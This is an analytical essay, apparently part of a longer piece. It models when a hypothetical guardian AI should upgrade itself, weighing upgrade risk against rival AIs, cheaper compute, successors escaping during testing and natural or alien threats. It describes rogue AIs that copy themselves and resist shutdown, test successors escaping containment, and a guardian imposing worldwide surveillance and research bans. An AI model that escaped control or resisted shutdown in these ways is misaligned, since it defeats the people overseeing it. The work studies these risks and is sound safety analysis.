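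If the guardian upgrades now, humanity can expect (1 − p)/h₁ more years. Waiting one more year adds the year itself. The research done in that year lowers the upgrade risk by gp, which is worth gp/h₁ years. Against this, there is a chance h₀ of a disaster that would cost humanity the (1 − p)/h₁ years it could have had. The guardian should upgrade when the gain and the loss are equal:

1 + gp/h₁ = h₀(1 − p)/h₁

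Multiplying both sides by h₁ and solving for p gives

p* = (h₀ − h₁)/(h₀ + g)

The wait is again ln(p₀/p*)/g. Bostrom derives a formula of the same form for the death rates of individual people before and after superintelligence. The application to a guardian is new, and any errors in it are not Bostrom's or Binder's.

If h₁ is zero, the formula reduces to Binder's. If h₁ equals h₀, the upgrade doesn't lower the hazard, so p* is zero. Since the upgrade risk never quite reaches zero, however good the research gets, the guardian should never upgrade for safety's sake. It might still want to upgrade for other reasons, such as the good its successor could do, but the formula doesn't include those.

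The odd advice about stalled research also disappears. When g is zero, p* equals the share of the hazard that the successor would remove. A successor that halves the hazard doubles humanity's expected survival time, so an upgrade with a 50% chance of failure leaves that expectation unchanged, and the guardian should refuse anything riskier.

While research continues, the guardian should wait for a much lower upgrade risk. Suppose h₀ is 1 in 1,000, g is 10% and p₀ is 50%. If the successor would halve the hazard, the guardian should wait 46 years, until the upgrade risk has fallen to 0.5%. If the successor would remove only a hundredth of the hazard, the guardian should wait 85 years, until the risk has fallen to 0.01%.

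A danger that no successor could reduce adds equally to h₀ and h₁, so it cancels out of h₀ − h₁. The vacuum phase transition that Bostrom mentions may be a danger of this kind. Such a danger remains in h₀ + g, where it lowers p* very slightly, so if anything it is a reason to be more careful with the upgrade. Only dangers that a successor could reduce give the guardian a safety reason to upgrade, and the better the guardian already is at its job, the fewer of these remain.

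### When research can't remove all the risk

In both formulas, research can bring the upgrade risk as close to zero as the guardian likes, but in practice there may be a limit. If the guardian has slightly misdescribed the goals it wants its successor to keep, further tests against that description will only make it more confident in the wrong successor. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its own method for controlling the risks of self-modification cannot repair a misspecified objective, however it budgets errors. Proofs have the same weakness, because a valid proof from a false assumption does not guarantee that its conclusion is true.

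Suppose the upgrade risk can never fall below 1%, and only the part above 1% shrinks by the usual 10% a year. In Binder's model with a hazard of 1 in 1,000, the guardian should then upgrade when the risk has fallen to about 2%, instead of 1%. It should still wait about 39 years, because no amount of waiting will remove the 1% floor.

If the successor would reduce the hazard but not eliminate it, the floor can rule out the upgrade altogether. At a floor of f, the guardian compares an expected (1 − f)/h₁ years if it upgrades with 1/h₀ years if it never does. Upgrading is better only if the successor would remove a larger share of the hazard than f. With a 1% floor, upgrading is well worth it if the successor would remove half the hazard, but not if it would remove only half a per cent. In the second case, even a billion more years of research would not make the upgrade worthwhile, unless the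 guardian found a different line of research with a lower floor.

### A hundred upgrades

The guardian might prefer many small upgrades to one large one. Research on today's systems may not carry over to much more capable ones, and a slightly more capable guardian may be better at aligning the next version. Gan tests a similar idea by letting the AI company choose when to take a 12-month pause for safety research. If early knowledge keeps its full value, the company should pause at the very start. If half of it is lost as the systems improve, and research becomes three times as productive, the company should pause in the tenth month instead. This reduces the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% to 27%.

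The risks of small upgrades add up, just as repeated chances of misjudging a successor do. If each of 100 upgrades has a 1% chance of corrupting the guardian's goals, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all.

This assumes that the failures are independent. If the 1% is instead the chance that the guardian's method has a single flaw, which would ruin the first upgrade or none at all, then the goals have a 99% chance of surviving any number of upgrades. One attraction of proof is that when a guardian approves every upgrade by a proof from the same assumptions, the risk that those assumptions are false doesn't grow with each upgrade. Mistakes in individual proofs and hardware faults would still add risk each time, but a careful machine may be able to make them extremely rare.

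The guardian can also keep the total risk down by making each upgrade safer than the last. Wu and colleagues start from the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for complicated learning systems, so Wu and colleagues accept statistical evidence instead and limit the chance of ever adopting a change that is no improvement. One of their schedules divides a total allowance of, say, 5% by k(k + 1) for the kth test. The first test gets an allowance of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are.

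In simulations with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each of four settings, at most 0.2% of the runs with shrinking allowances adopted a change that was no improvement, compared with 3 to 4% when every test had a fixed allowance of 5%. But shrinking the allowances also led to more real improvements being rejected and to worse systems at the end, and almost all the errors it prevented were useless changes rather than harmful ones. A guardian should accept this trade-off more readily than an engineer would, because it loses only some time by missing an improvement but may lose everything if its goal is corrupted.

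Greater safety may also take less extra time than expected. Suppose each of the 100 upgrades starts with a 50% risk, which research lowers by the usual 10% a year. Bringing each risk down to 1% takes 39 years, or 3,900 years for all the upgrades, and gives the goals a 37% chance of surviving. Bringing each down to 0.01% takes a little more than twice as long, 85 years each or 8,500 in all, and raises that chance to 99%. But the guardian must survive that long. Over 8,500 years, a steady hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year adds up to about an 8% chance of disaster, while at 1 in 1,000 a year the guardian would almost certainly never finish.

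Wu and colleagues show that if the evidence from any one test is limited in strength, the statistical method's allowances will eventually shrink so far that no further upgrade can pass, and the system will stop improving. To keep upgrading forever at a limited total risk, the guardian would need stronger and stronger evidence. The amount needed grows slowly, however. By one of their formulas, the thousandth test needs less than twice as much evidence as the tenth to detect an improvement of the same size.

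A long series of upgrades could also go wrong gradually. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies an agent that starts with the right goals but discounts the future and sometimes makes choices that are slightly worse than the best available, judged by its own values at the time. If it values each step 1% less than the one before, losing everything about 900 steps from now seems 10,000 times less serious than losing everything today. It may therefore accept a self-modification that will be ruinous later. In the worst case, its losses grow exponentially with the number of steps.

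Mistaken beliefs do not compound in this way. Tětek and colleagues find that an agent that has slightly wrong beliefs, but always makes the best choice given them, loses no more by modifying itself than it would have lost anyway. The decline they describe is also a worst case, in a model where the agent can change anything about itself and nobody can correct it. It is slower for agents that discount the future less, so a guardian should value the distant future almost as much as the present.

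Everitt and others had proved earlier that self-modification is harmless for perfectly rational agents, but no real guardian would be perfectly rational. A survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), treats it as an open question how well goals survive long sequences of updates in systems built on language models. It also warns that when an upgrade changes the part of the system that chooses future upgrades, any earlier guarantee needs checking again. A guardian therefore cannot work out its method once and then apply it a hundred times without rechecking it.

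### Thinking faster

A guardian could try to shorten all these waits by thinking faster. Suppose it faces a hazard of 2 in 10 billion, so that its best wait is 193 years, and then speeds up its research a thousandfold. If the research is all thinking, g also rises a thousandfold, and the best wait shrinks to about three months.

Some of the research will have to move at the speed of the physical world. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, examines what happens when computation speeds up and its surroundings do not. Even a very fast controller has to wait for information before making decisions, because signals cannot travel faster than light, and it has to wait for machinery to respond. When a task includes steps that must happen in order, the slowest chain of such steps limits the speed of the whole task, however many processors work on the rest.

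If a tenth of the guardian's research has to happen in real time, thinking a thousand times faster speeds up the research only about ten times, and thinking even faster would hardly help. The best wait is then about 22 years instead of three months.

Testing is the part most likely to be slow. Sandberg notes that the time needed to find bugs in software is proportional to the average time between failures, and that when a system interacts with people or its surroundings, testing can go no faster than they do. To be 95% confident that a successor goes wrong less than once a century on average, the guardian would need to watch it run without a fault for about 300 years. It could watch 300 copies for one year, but only if the fault is equally likely to appear at any time. A fault that develops over generations, as the successor and a human society adapt to each other, would not show up in any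 of the copies within a year. The guardian could simulate the society to look for such faults, but it would then have to trust that the simulation was accurate.

Faster thinking may also make the guardian's goals drift sooner. Sandberg argues that the amount of change a system goes through threatens its identity, however long the change takes, and that faster information processing makes change accumulate faster. A guardian that thinks a thousand times faster for a century has 100,000 years' worth of thoughts in which to change its mind. If the main hazard of waiting is goal drift, speeding up the guardian's thoughts may raise h as much as g. In Binder's formula, p* depends only on the ratio of h to g, so if both rise a thousandfold, the guardian upgrades a thousand times sooner, at the same upgrade risk and with the same chance of having gone wrong while it waited. It would be safer only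 from dangers whose rate doesn't depend on how fast it thinks, such as asteroids.

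## Rival and rogue AIs under a guardian that is not improving

The best wait in Binder's model ranges from 17 to 14,700 years, but the model assumes that the danger is the same every year. The danger from rivals may grow, because a guardian at fixed capability would have to hold them off in year 5,000 with the same abilities it had in year one, while everyone else might have kept learning.

A rival could come from three places, leaving aside competition among the guardian's own parts and distant colonies that drift out of its reach. People could build one in secret, an AI that predates the guardian could have gone unnoticed, or an unfinished successor could escape while the guardian is testing it. The danger from secret projects grows as AI becomes cheaper to build, whereas the danger from old AIs should shrink as the guardian searches for them. The guardian's own alignment work creates the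 danger from unfinished successors, which depends on how much testing the guardian does.

### AIs from before the guardian

By the time anyone can build a guardian, there will probably be many AIs that are only slightly less capable. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) explains why a dangerous model is hard to get rid of once it has been trained. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that AI companies use, but the finished model runs on only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, and training normally leaves copies on many chips. Nobody yet knows how to prove to others that every copy is gone.

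The guardian is better placed here than Barnett's governments because it has to convince only itself, not other governments. If it trains a model on its own machines and then deletes every copy, it may be able to know that none remain. But for models that companies and armies trained before it existed, it has to rely on whatever records they kept.

An old AI might also be running already. Barnett describes future systems that could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new machines and adapt to shutdown attempts, all without human help. He cites a RAND report on extreme ways of stopping such a system, including disrupting electronics with electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, but thinks even these might fail. A guardian would probably have gentler methods, but it might still have to seriously harm the people it protects to remove a rogue AI.

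An old AI is weaker than the guardian and can become a rival only by improving. A careful AI would put that off, as Sable does, but a careless one would not. Each year of searching should leave the guardian with fewer places to look, but if it finds nothing, it can't tell whether an AI is hiding well or doesn't exist.

### The falling cost of a dangerous AI

Building a rival in secret gets easier over time. At first it might take a data centre the size of a small city, which even a human inspector could find. But researchers keep discovering how to train equally capable AIs with less computing power. This is known as algorithmic progress, though some of it comes from better training data. If this continues, the same project will eventually fit in a university laboratory, and perhaps one day on a single consumer graphics card. Barnett thinks that once a single card is enough, governments could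 no longer control AI by controlling computing power.

A guardian that doesn't improve while AI gets cheaper will eventually expect a rival that it can't prevent. Race pressure could then return, because the guardian will have a reason to upgrade before the rival appears, even if it hasn't finished aligning its successor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar choice for human leaders who have agreed to a halt. They may have to weigh the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence anyway against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

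How soon the guardian would face this choice depends on how fast costs fall, and estimates vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a similar rate using the prices of running models. The price of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware.

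Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the least computing anyone had needed to reach each level of ability. On a weighted average, that amount fell 60-fold per year. But according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the weights were subjective and the median was only 16-fold. That article surveys the published estimates and puts progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Its author warns that this guess might change from day to day. Good data is scarce because outsiders often don't know how much computing went into a model.

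Chips are getting cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by about 30% a year, on top of any progress in algorithms.

All these figures come from a period when AI companies were rapidly increasing the size of their training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that this growth may explain most of the measured progress. Some inventions save more computing in larger training runs, so a single one can keep producing gains for years as training runs grow, and those gains look like a stream of new inventions.

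The main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that it was about 6 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in tiny training runs, and about 28 times as efficient in runs a hundred times larger. Overall, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling roughly every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at a fixed, small size, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the switch to the transformer.

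This would help a guardian a great deal, because keeping everyone else's training runs small would also slow their research. But the evidence is thin. Epoch AI points out that the researchers experimented with small training runs and extrapolated the results to runs about 100,000 times larger.

### A margin of a million

Suppose the guardian reliably notices any project that costs more than one millionth of what a dangerous AI costs to build on the day the guardian takes charge. If that cost is $10 billion, the guardian notices any project above $10,000. By Scher and colleagues' figures, $10,000 would not have bought even one of the H100 chips that companies used for training in 2025.

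At first, everyone is safely below the level at which a secret project could succeed. If the cost falls by a factor r each year, the margin lasts for t years, where

r^t = 1,000,000

so that

t = ln(1,000,000)/ln r

With costs falling threefold a year, t is 13.8/1.10, or about 12.6 years. The table gives the results for other rates.

| What makes a dangerous AI cheaper | Yearly fall in cost | How long the margin lasts |
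|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, at the highest estimate | 60-fold | 3.4 years |
| Algorithms, at Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 6 years |
| Algorithms at threefold, and cheaper chips | 3.9-fold | 10 years |
| Algorithms at threefold | 3-fold | 12.6 years |
| Algorithms, if training runs stay small | 1.9-fold | 22 years |
| Cheaper chips alone | 1.3-fold | 53 years |
| Very slow progress of any kind | 1% | 1,400 years |

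Better detection would gain the guardian little time. If it could notice projects a thousand times smaller still, its margin would last another 6.3 years, assuming costs fall to a third each year. Slowing that fall would help much more.

The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that costs can fall forever. An AI that could challenge a guardian must need some minimum amount of computing, and if the guardian can always notice a project of that size, the margin never runs out. Nobody knows what the minimum is. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the minimum for human-level intelligence may be low, but one human-level mind could not challenge a guardian.

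In another respect, the calculation is too optimistic. As AI becomes cheaper, more people can afford to try to build it, so stopping them "reliably" requires a lower miss rate. If 10,000 groups tried every year, the guardian missed one in a million, and every miss were fatal, the misses alone would create a hazard of about 1 in 100 a year. At that hazard, the best wait in Binder's model was only 17 years.

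### Banning research

The obvious way to slow the fall in costs is to ban research into more capable AI. Scher and colleagues admit such bans are normally a bad idea, but they think a halt needs one because AIs could otherwise keep improving through better algorithms. They also think governments could enforce it, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Barnett expects governments would need some limits on research for any halt longer than a few months. Forethought is less sure that a ban is necessary, because a firm limit on the size of training runs may hold for longer than Scher and colleagues calculated.

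Chips would keep improving even under a perfect ban on AI research, and at 1.3-fold a year they would use up the margin in 53 years. The margin would last 193 years, one of the waits that Binder's model gives for a very safe guardian, only if computing costs fell by no more than about 7% a year. It would last 14,700 years only if they fell by no more than 0.1% a year. The guardian would have to stop almost all progress in computing, and might have to restrict parts of mathematics and neuroscience as well. Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) warns that stopping such progress entirely could require authoritarian-seeming measures or a general economic slowdown. The guardian can therefore protect itself from rivals, but doing so may make the wait much worse for the people living through it.

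Progress can also come in leaps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A guardian with a millionfold margin could survive many such leaps. The greater danger is an entirely different kind of AI that needs hardly any computing, because its discovery might eliminate the whole margin at once. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, disagree about how likely this is. One expects researchers to find an algorithm that makes an AI superhuman on modest hardware, while another largely discounts the possibility because most past progress has depended on large amounts of computing.

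The guardian would also have to stop other people's AIs from doing the banned research. An author at Epoch AI gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would make AI software 100,000 times as efficient in one year. That would reduce a millionfold margin to a tenfold one. The author thinks a shortage of computing power will probably prevent this, and a guardian that controls the supply of chips could make the shortage worse.

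### How long people could keep up a halt

No one has ever tried to halt AI progress for decades, but Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to ban large training runs and dangerous research. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. If training a dangerous AI takes 10,000 to 100,000 such chips, this limit is 625 to 6,250 times lower than what is needed. If research were not banned and the computing power needed fell threefold a year, the limit would work for six to eight years. The guardian's millionfold margin would last only about five to seven years longer, even though it is hundreds of times larger.

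Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as necessary, potentially decades, but concede this may not be practical. They name countries outside the agreement and secret state projects in countries inside it as possible causes of failure. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, others would probably catch up within a couple of years.

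*AI 2040* is more pessimistic about stopping completely. In a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, it says that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another dangerous race. This is a large part of why it recommends slow, supervised progress instead.

Alexander gives three main reasons why the parties to even a good agreement can't wait forever. Treaties break down, as the START nuclear treaties did after a few decades and the Iran nuclear deal after about two years. Inspectors might also miss 1.5% of existing chips, and he reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a secret project using them would take something over a decade to become decisive. Finally, AI will become cheap enough within a few decades that nobody can enforce the agreement.

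A commenter on *AI 2040* thinks a halt could last somewhat longer, and suggests that heavy restrictions on computing would often gain 15 to 30 years, even if research on algorithms continued. All these figures are informed guesses. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the *AI 2040* team had differing intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain.

A guardian would avoid most of the political problems. It would have no treaty partner that might withdraw, and it wouldn't need rival states to trust each other's inspections. Barnett worries that leaders might be unwilling to punish violations, but a guardian could make enforcement part of its purpose. It should also be much better than human inspectors at finding hidden chips.

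Alexander agrees that trustworthy AI enforcers would change the situation. In the plan he describes, people eventually give aligned AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons. He thinks going slowly would then be much less dangerous, and that people should let the AIs take until 2100 to prepare for superintelligence if they need that long. These AIs are the closest the proposals come to a waiting guardian, since they keep the peace while putting off a large increase in their own intelligence. But 2100 is only 60 years after the handover in the scenario. Better enforcement removes the danger that the agreement will collapse, but AI keeps getting cheaper unless the enforcers also prevent that.

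### Growing without becoming more intelligent

A guardian can grow stronger without changing the design of its mind. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposes an AI that is strongly inhibited from rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would have worldwide surveillance systems, robot factories and a huge number of robots. Such a guardian could add sensors, inspectors and defences every year.

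Suppose costs fall threefold a year, and each year the guardian learns to notice projects half as large as before. The margin then shrinks only 1.5-fold a year and lasts 34 years instead of 12.6. If the guardian's detection improved threefold a year, the margin would not shrink.

The guardian couldn't improve at that rate forever, because it would eventually be watching every computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and consider it morally undesirable in any case. A guardian could probably do it, though people would lose much of their privacy. Its security would then depend on whether it understood everything it saw.

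Goertzel thinks his AI Nanny could recognise that somebody was building something smarter than itself. He compares it to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The person could go on doing this for a thousand years without becoming more intelligent, provided the chimps stayed as they were.

The comparison with chimps is helpful, but it leaves out that the people the guardian supervises, or their ancestors, built the guardian, while chimps have never built anything more intelligent than a chimp. Those builders had enormous resources and nobody to stop them, so a repeat would be far harder. Still, the guardian can't assume that a project is harmless just because the people working on it are less intelligent than it is.

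Goertzel himself admits an exception. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AIs will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this applies to AIs competing with others about as powerful as themselves, and so not to the Nanny, unless it met alien minds or somebody managed to "sneak past its defenses and create competitively powerful and smart AI systems". If he is right, a rival could threaten the guardian's safety and also make it less benevolent, by giving it a need to seek ever more power.

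A rival that got past the defences would start far behind the guardian. If it began with a millionth of the guardian's resources and doubled them every month, it would need 20 months to catch up, and it would have to avoid notice while becoming one of the largest organisations in the world. A rival that is only growing in resources may well be unable to close the gap.

The guardian's extra factories and robots would be less useful against a more intelligent rival. Such a rival might find a weakness that the guardian couldn't understand, and a guardian at fixed capability could not become more intelligent in response. The risk therefore depends largely on whether a small project could build such a rival. If the largest gains in AI continue to require large amounts of computing, as they seem to have so far, the guardian's control of computing protects it from more intelligent rivals as well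 as from ones with more resources.

### Successors that get loose

The guardian can't apply its ban on research to its own work on a successor. Its laboratory has plenty of computing power and the best methods in the world, so a rival could appear there however expensive AI remains for everyone else. Barnett advises governments never to train a catastrophically dangerous model, because containing one afterwards is much harder. The guardian can follow this advice only if it can work out how to align a successor through theory, or through experiments on systems too weak to threaten it.

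If the guardian does build something much more intelligent than itself for testing, it takes the chimp's place in Goertzel's comparison. The plan Alexander describes avoids putting people in that position. Researchers would pause at AIs about as capable as the greatest human geniuses and keep them in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying an AI out would take decades. Other AIs would watch everything these AIs did. If one escaped anyway, people would be ready to bargain with it rather than simply treat it as an enemy. Alexander thinks careful enough precautions would work for AIs at that level but not for a superintelligence. A guardian could likewise limit its tests to successors slightly more capable than itself, but what it learned might not apply to the more powerful one it wanted to build.

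Even a small risk of escape can matter more than all the other dangers of waiting. Suppose the guardian tests one unfinished successor a year, and each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance that the successor escapes and defeats the guardian. If the guardian otherwise faces a hazard of 2 in 10 billion a year, testing is 500,000 times more dangerous than all the other hazards together. With an upgrade risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Binder's formula gives a best wait of 62 years, compared with 193 without the testing risk. If the upgrade risk falls by only 0.1% a year, testing shortens the best wait from 14,700 years to about 1,700, with a 16% chance of an escape during the wait and a 9% risk in the upgrade itself.

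These figures assume that the guardian must keep testing for as long as it waits, but it can stop whenever a test would do more harm than good. Suppose each test removes a tenth of the remaining upgrade risk. When that risk is 1%, a test lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which is ten times the chance that the test leads to an escape, so the test is well worth running. Once the upgrade risk falls to about 0.1%, the next test would add as much danger as it removed. The guardian could then stop testing and continue with theory alone, which would end the danger from its laboratory without forcing it to upgrade. But if only further tests could make the upgrade safer, extra time would not help unless the guardian found a safer way to run them.

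## Natural disasters and other civilisations

Even with its laboratory secure, the guardian could lose everything to an asteroid, an exploding star or a civilisation from another galaxy. The second premise of the argument for patience is that none of these dangers imposes a deadline. Geology and astronomy provide fairly good figures for the natural dangers, but those for other civilisations involve much more guesswork.

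### The record of the last 200,000 years

Nobody can measure the rate of human extinction directly, because it has never happened. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the yearly risk from natural causes could be, given that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. The estimate covers all natural causes, including any that nobody has thought of.

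At a constant extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. If we count instead from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the annual risk that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

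Only a species that has survived long enough to do science can make this calculation, so our long record might just be luck. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' simplest model of this effect, the limits rise by less than a factor of two. They argue that if the risk were high, most of the species that survived to do science would have developed it unusually early, so their records would be short. For example, if extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science typically took a million, the few species that reached science would do so after about 1,000 years on average.

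The reply fails if developing science always takes a long, fixed time, because every species able to ask the question would then have a long record of survival, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed time implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools about 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

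The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk since prehistory, which excludes rogue AIs and failed upgrades. A guardian could use 1 in 87,000 a year as a pessimistic estimate of the chance of natural extinction. If its upgrade risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Binder's formula gives a best wait of 84 years, during which the chance of natural extinction is about 0.1%. Even that estimate assumes that the guardian protects people no better than Stone Age humans protected themselves.

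### Disasters that a guardian could handle

Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres are far more common, occurring once every 17,000 years by one recent estimate, but they don't seem to threaten the whole species. The most severe eruption of the last two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

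Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that a dominant institution run by AIs could easily survive natural disasters. It could keep copies of everything important all over the world, so only a global disaster would threaten it. Asteroids and eruptions do most of their global damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, and AIs could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. Biological diseases couldn't infect them.

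The guardian also has to keep the people in its care alive, which means feeding them through years without harvests and stopping pandemics before they spread. Neither task seems to need a more intelligent guardian, since large food stores would be enough for the first, and Forethought expects future technology to be extremely effective against pandemics and asteroids. The guardian could also make some mistakes without humanity going extinct. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everybody, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves.

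Even an asteroid with a known arrival date would set a deadline for upgrading only if the guardian couldn't deflect it without a successor.

As the Sun grows hotter, it will kill all complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, and it will probably swallow the planet in seven or eight billion. Forethought thinks millions of years would be more than enough to reach other solar systems, so even a guardian that never upgraded could probably move people in time.

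### Exploding stars

A supernova, the explosion of a star, could destroy the ozone layer and cause a mass extinction if it happened within about 20 parsecs (65 light years) of the Earth. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025), a count of hot, massive stars near the Sun, estimates that such a nearby supernova happens about 2.5 times every billion years. *The Nearby Star Formation and Supernova Histories Reconstructed from Young Star Clusters* (Swiggum, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) used the past movements of star clusters instead and found 0.55 supernovae per century in the whole Milky Way, close to the census's 0.5. Other methods give rates several times higher, but even ten nearby explosions every billion years would mean a yearly risk of only 1 in 100 million.

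A guardian could probably protect the Earth from an exploding star. In *Long-Term Prospects*, Ćirković and Vukotić (2016) design a shield for a civilisation with slightly better space technology than ours. They think such a civilisation could exist within a century. It would break up an icy body from the outer Solar System, 25 to 34 km in radius, and use electromagnetic fields to hold the pieces between the Earth and the star. The pieces would block nine-tenths of the gamma rays. Preventing the explosion would be far harder, because it would involve travelling to the star and removing an enormous amount of its matter.

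The shield has to be in place at the right moment, and nobody can yet predict accurately when a particular star will explode, though a successor might do better. But most stars that explode are massive and very bright, so the guardian would know whether any were close enough to matter. If none were, it would have little reason to worry for a long time, since a star moving at 10 km a second relative to the Sun takes about two million years to travel 20 parsecs. The long-run average therefore overstates the danger if the guardian has checked and found none nearby.

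### The decay of empty space

Vacuum decay, the phase transition Bostrom mentions, would be much harder to survive. If empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, a bubble of lower-energy space could form and spread at almost the speed of light, changing the laws of physics inside it. Current particle physics implies this is possible, but *Saving or Destroying the Universe with Axion-Like Particles* (2025) notes that the expected lifetime of our vacuum is longer than the present age of the universe.

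Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists about vacuum decay and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that the vacuum can decay. Their answers ranged from about zero to 95%, largely because they disagreed about how far to trust current theory at extremely high energies.

No known technology could stop a natural bubble, so a successor would help only if it discovered new physics. Bostrom uses the same danger to reject the rule of always planning for the worst case. In the worst case everything ends immediately, so anyone following the rule would just enjoy the present.

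The physicists also considered whether unlimited technology could cause vacuum decay, deliberately or by accident, assuming that decay is possible at all. The average answer was 18.8%, but eleven of the 20 answered zero, some because the heat of the early universe should already have triggered decay, and five gave at least 90%. If those five are right, the danger grows with technological power. A guardian at fixed capability could forbid the relevant experiments, while a successor might be able to perform far more dangerous ones, so vacuum decay is a better reason to be careful with an upgrade than to hurry it.

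### Civilisations that expand

The best-known attempt to estimate when we might meet aliens is the "grabby aliens" model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). A grabby civilisation expands in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and stops only when it meets another. No civilisation like ours can arise inside its territory. The model's three parameters are how steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation appearing rises with time, how common these civilisations are, and how fast they expand.

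The first parameter comes from the history of life. Hanson and colleagues assume that evolution must pass several hard steps, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is then proportional to t^n, so if n is 6, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64.

On the rare planets where every step succeeds, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. About 1.1 billion of those remain, which suggests four steps, but life appeared within about the first 0.4 billion, which suggests twelve. After adjustments for applying the rule to whole galaxies, Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value for n and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.

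These values make humanity look surprisingly early, because some stars will last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun and most civilisations should appear late in that span. Hanson and colleagues explain this by supposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent later ones from appearing. They then estimate how common such civilisations are by assuming that the present is a typical time for one to begin.

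Hanson and colleagues estimate that expanding alien civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light, because we see none in the sky. Slow expanders would be easy to see, as their territories would look much larger than the full moon. Fast expanders arrive soon after their light does, so there are few places where anyone could see them before being overrun.

Here are the times until our descendants would meet another civilisation in two versions of the model:

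| Chance of having met | Half the speed of light, n = 6 | Three-quarters of the speed of light, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% | 490 million years | 190 million years |
| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 880 million years |

These times assume that our descendants also expand, so that the two frontiers meet about halfway. A guardian that stayed near the Earth would have about twice as long. A civilisation in our own galaxy could reach us much sooner, but Hanson and colleagues think our galaxy has probably never had another one. We should expect even one only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one.

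### Meeting a stronger neighbour

Hanson and colleagues leave open whether two grabby civilisations would fight or keep a peaceful border. Forethought treats aliens as the main exception to its claim that a dominant institution could last for millions of years, because they might already be more powerful than the institution at first contact. A guardian that had kept its capability fixed would then be like a weak agent in Gans's jungle, and might lose a war or have to accept the stronger side's terms.

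A guardian that had merely waited a long time before upgrading would be much better off. If it waited 1,000 years and met another civilisation after 19 million, its successor would have had almost all of that time to develop. It would also lose very little territory. If both sides expand at half the speed of light, starting 1,000 years late moves the eventual border only 250 light years closer to home. Hurrying could be much worse, since a successor with the wrong goals might bargain well for itself and badly for humanity.

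The guardian would probably also see other civilisations coming. If one began expanding towards it from 200 million light years away at half the speed of light, the first light from that expansion would arrive 200 million years before the civilisation did. At 99% of the speed of light, the guardian would still have about two million years' warning (both figures ignore the expansion of space). It could continue its research and upgrade only when it saw a civilisation approaching.

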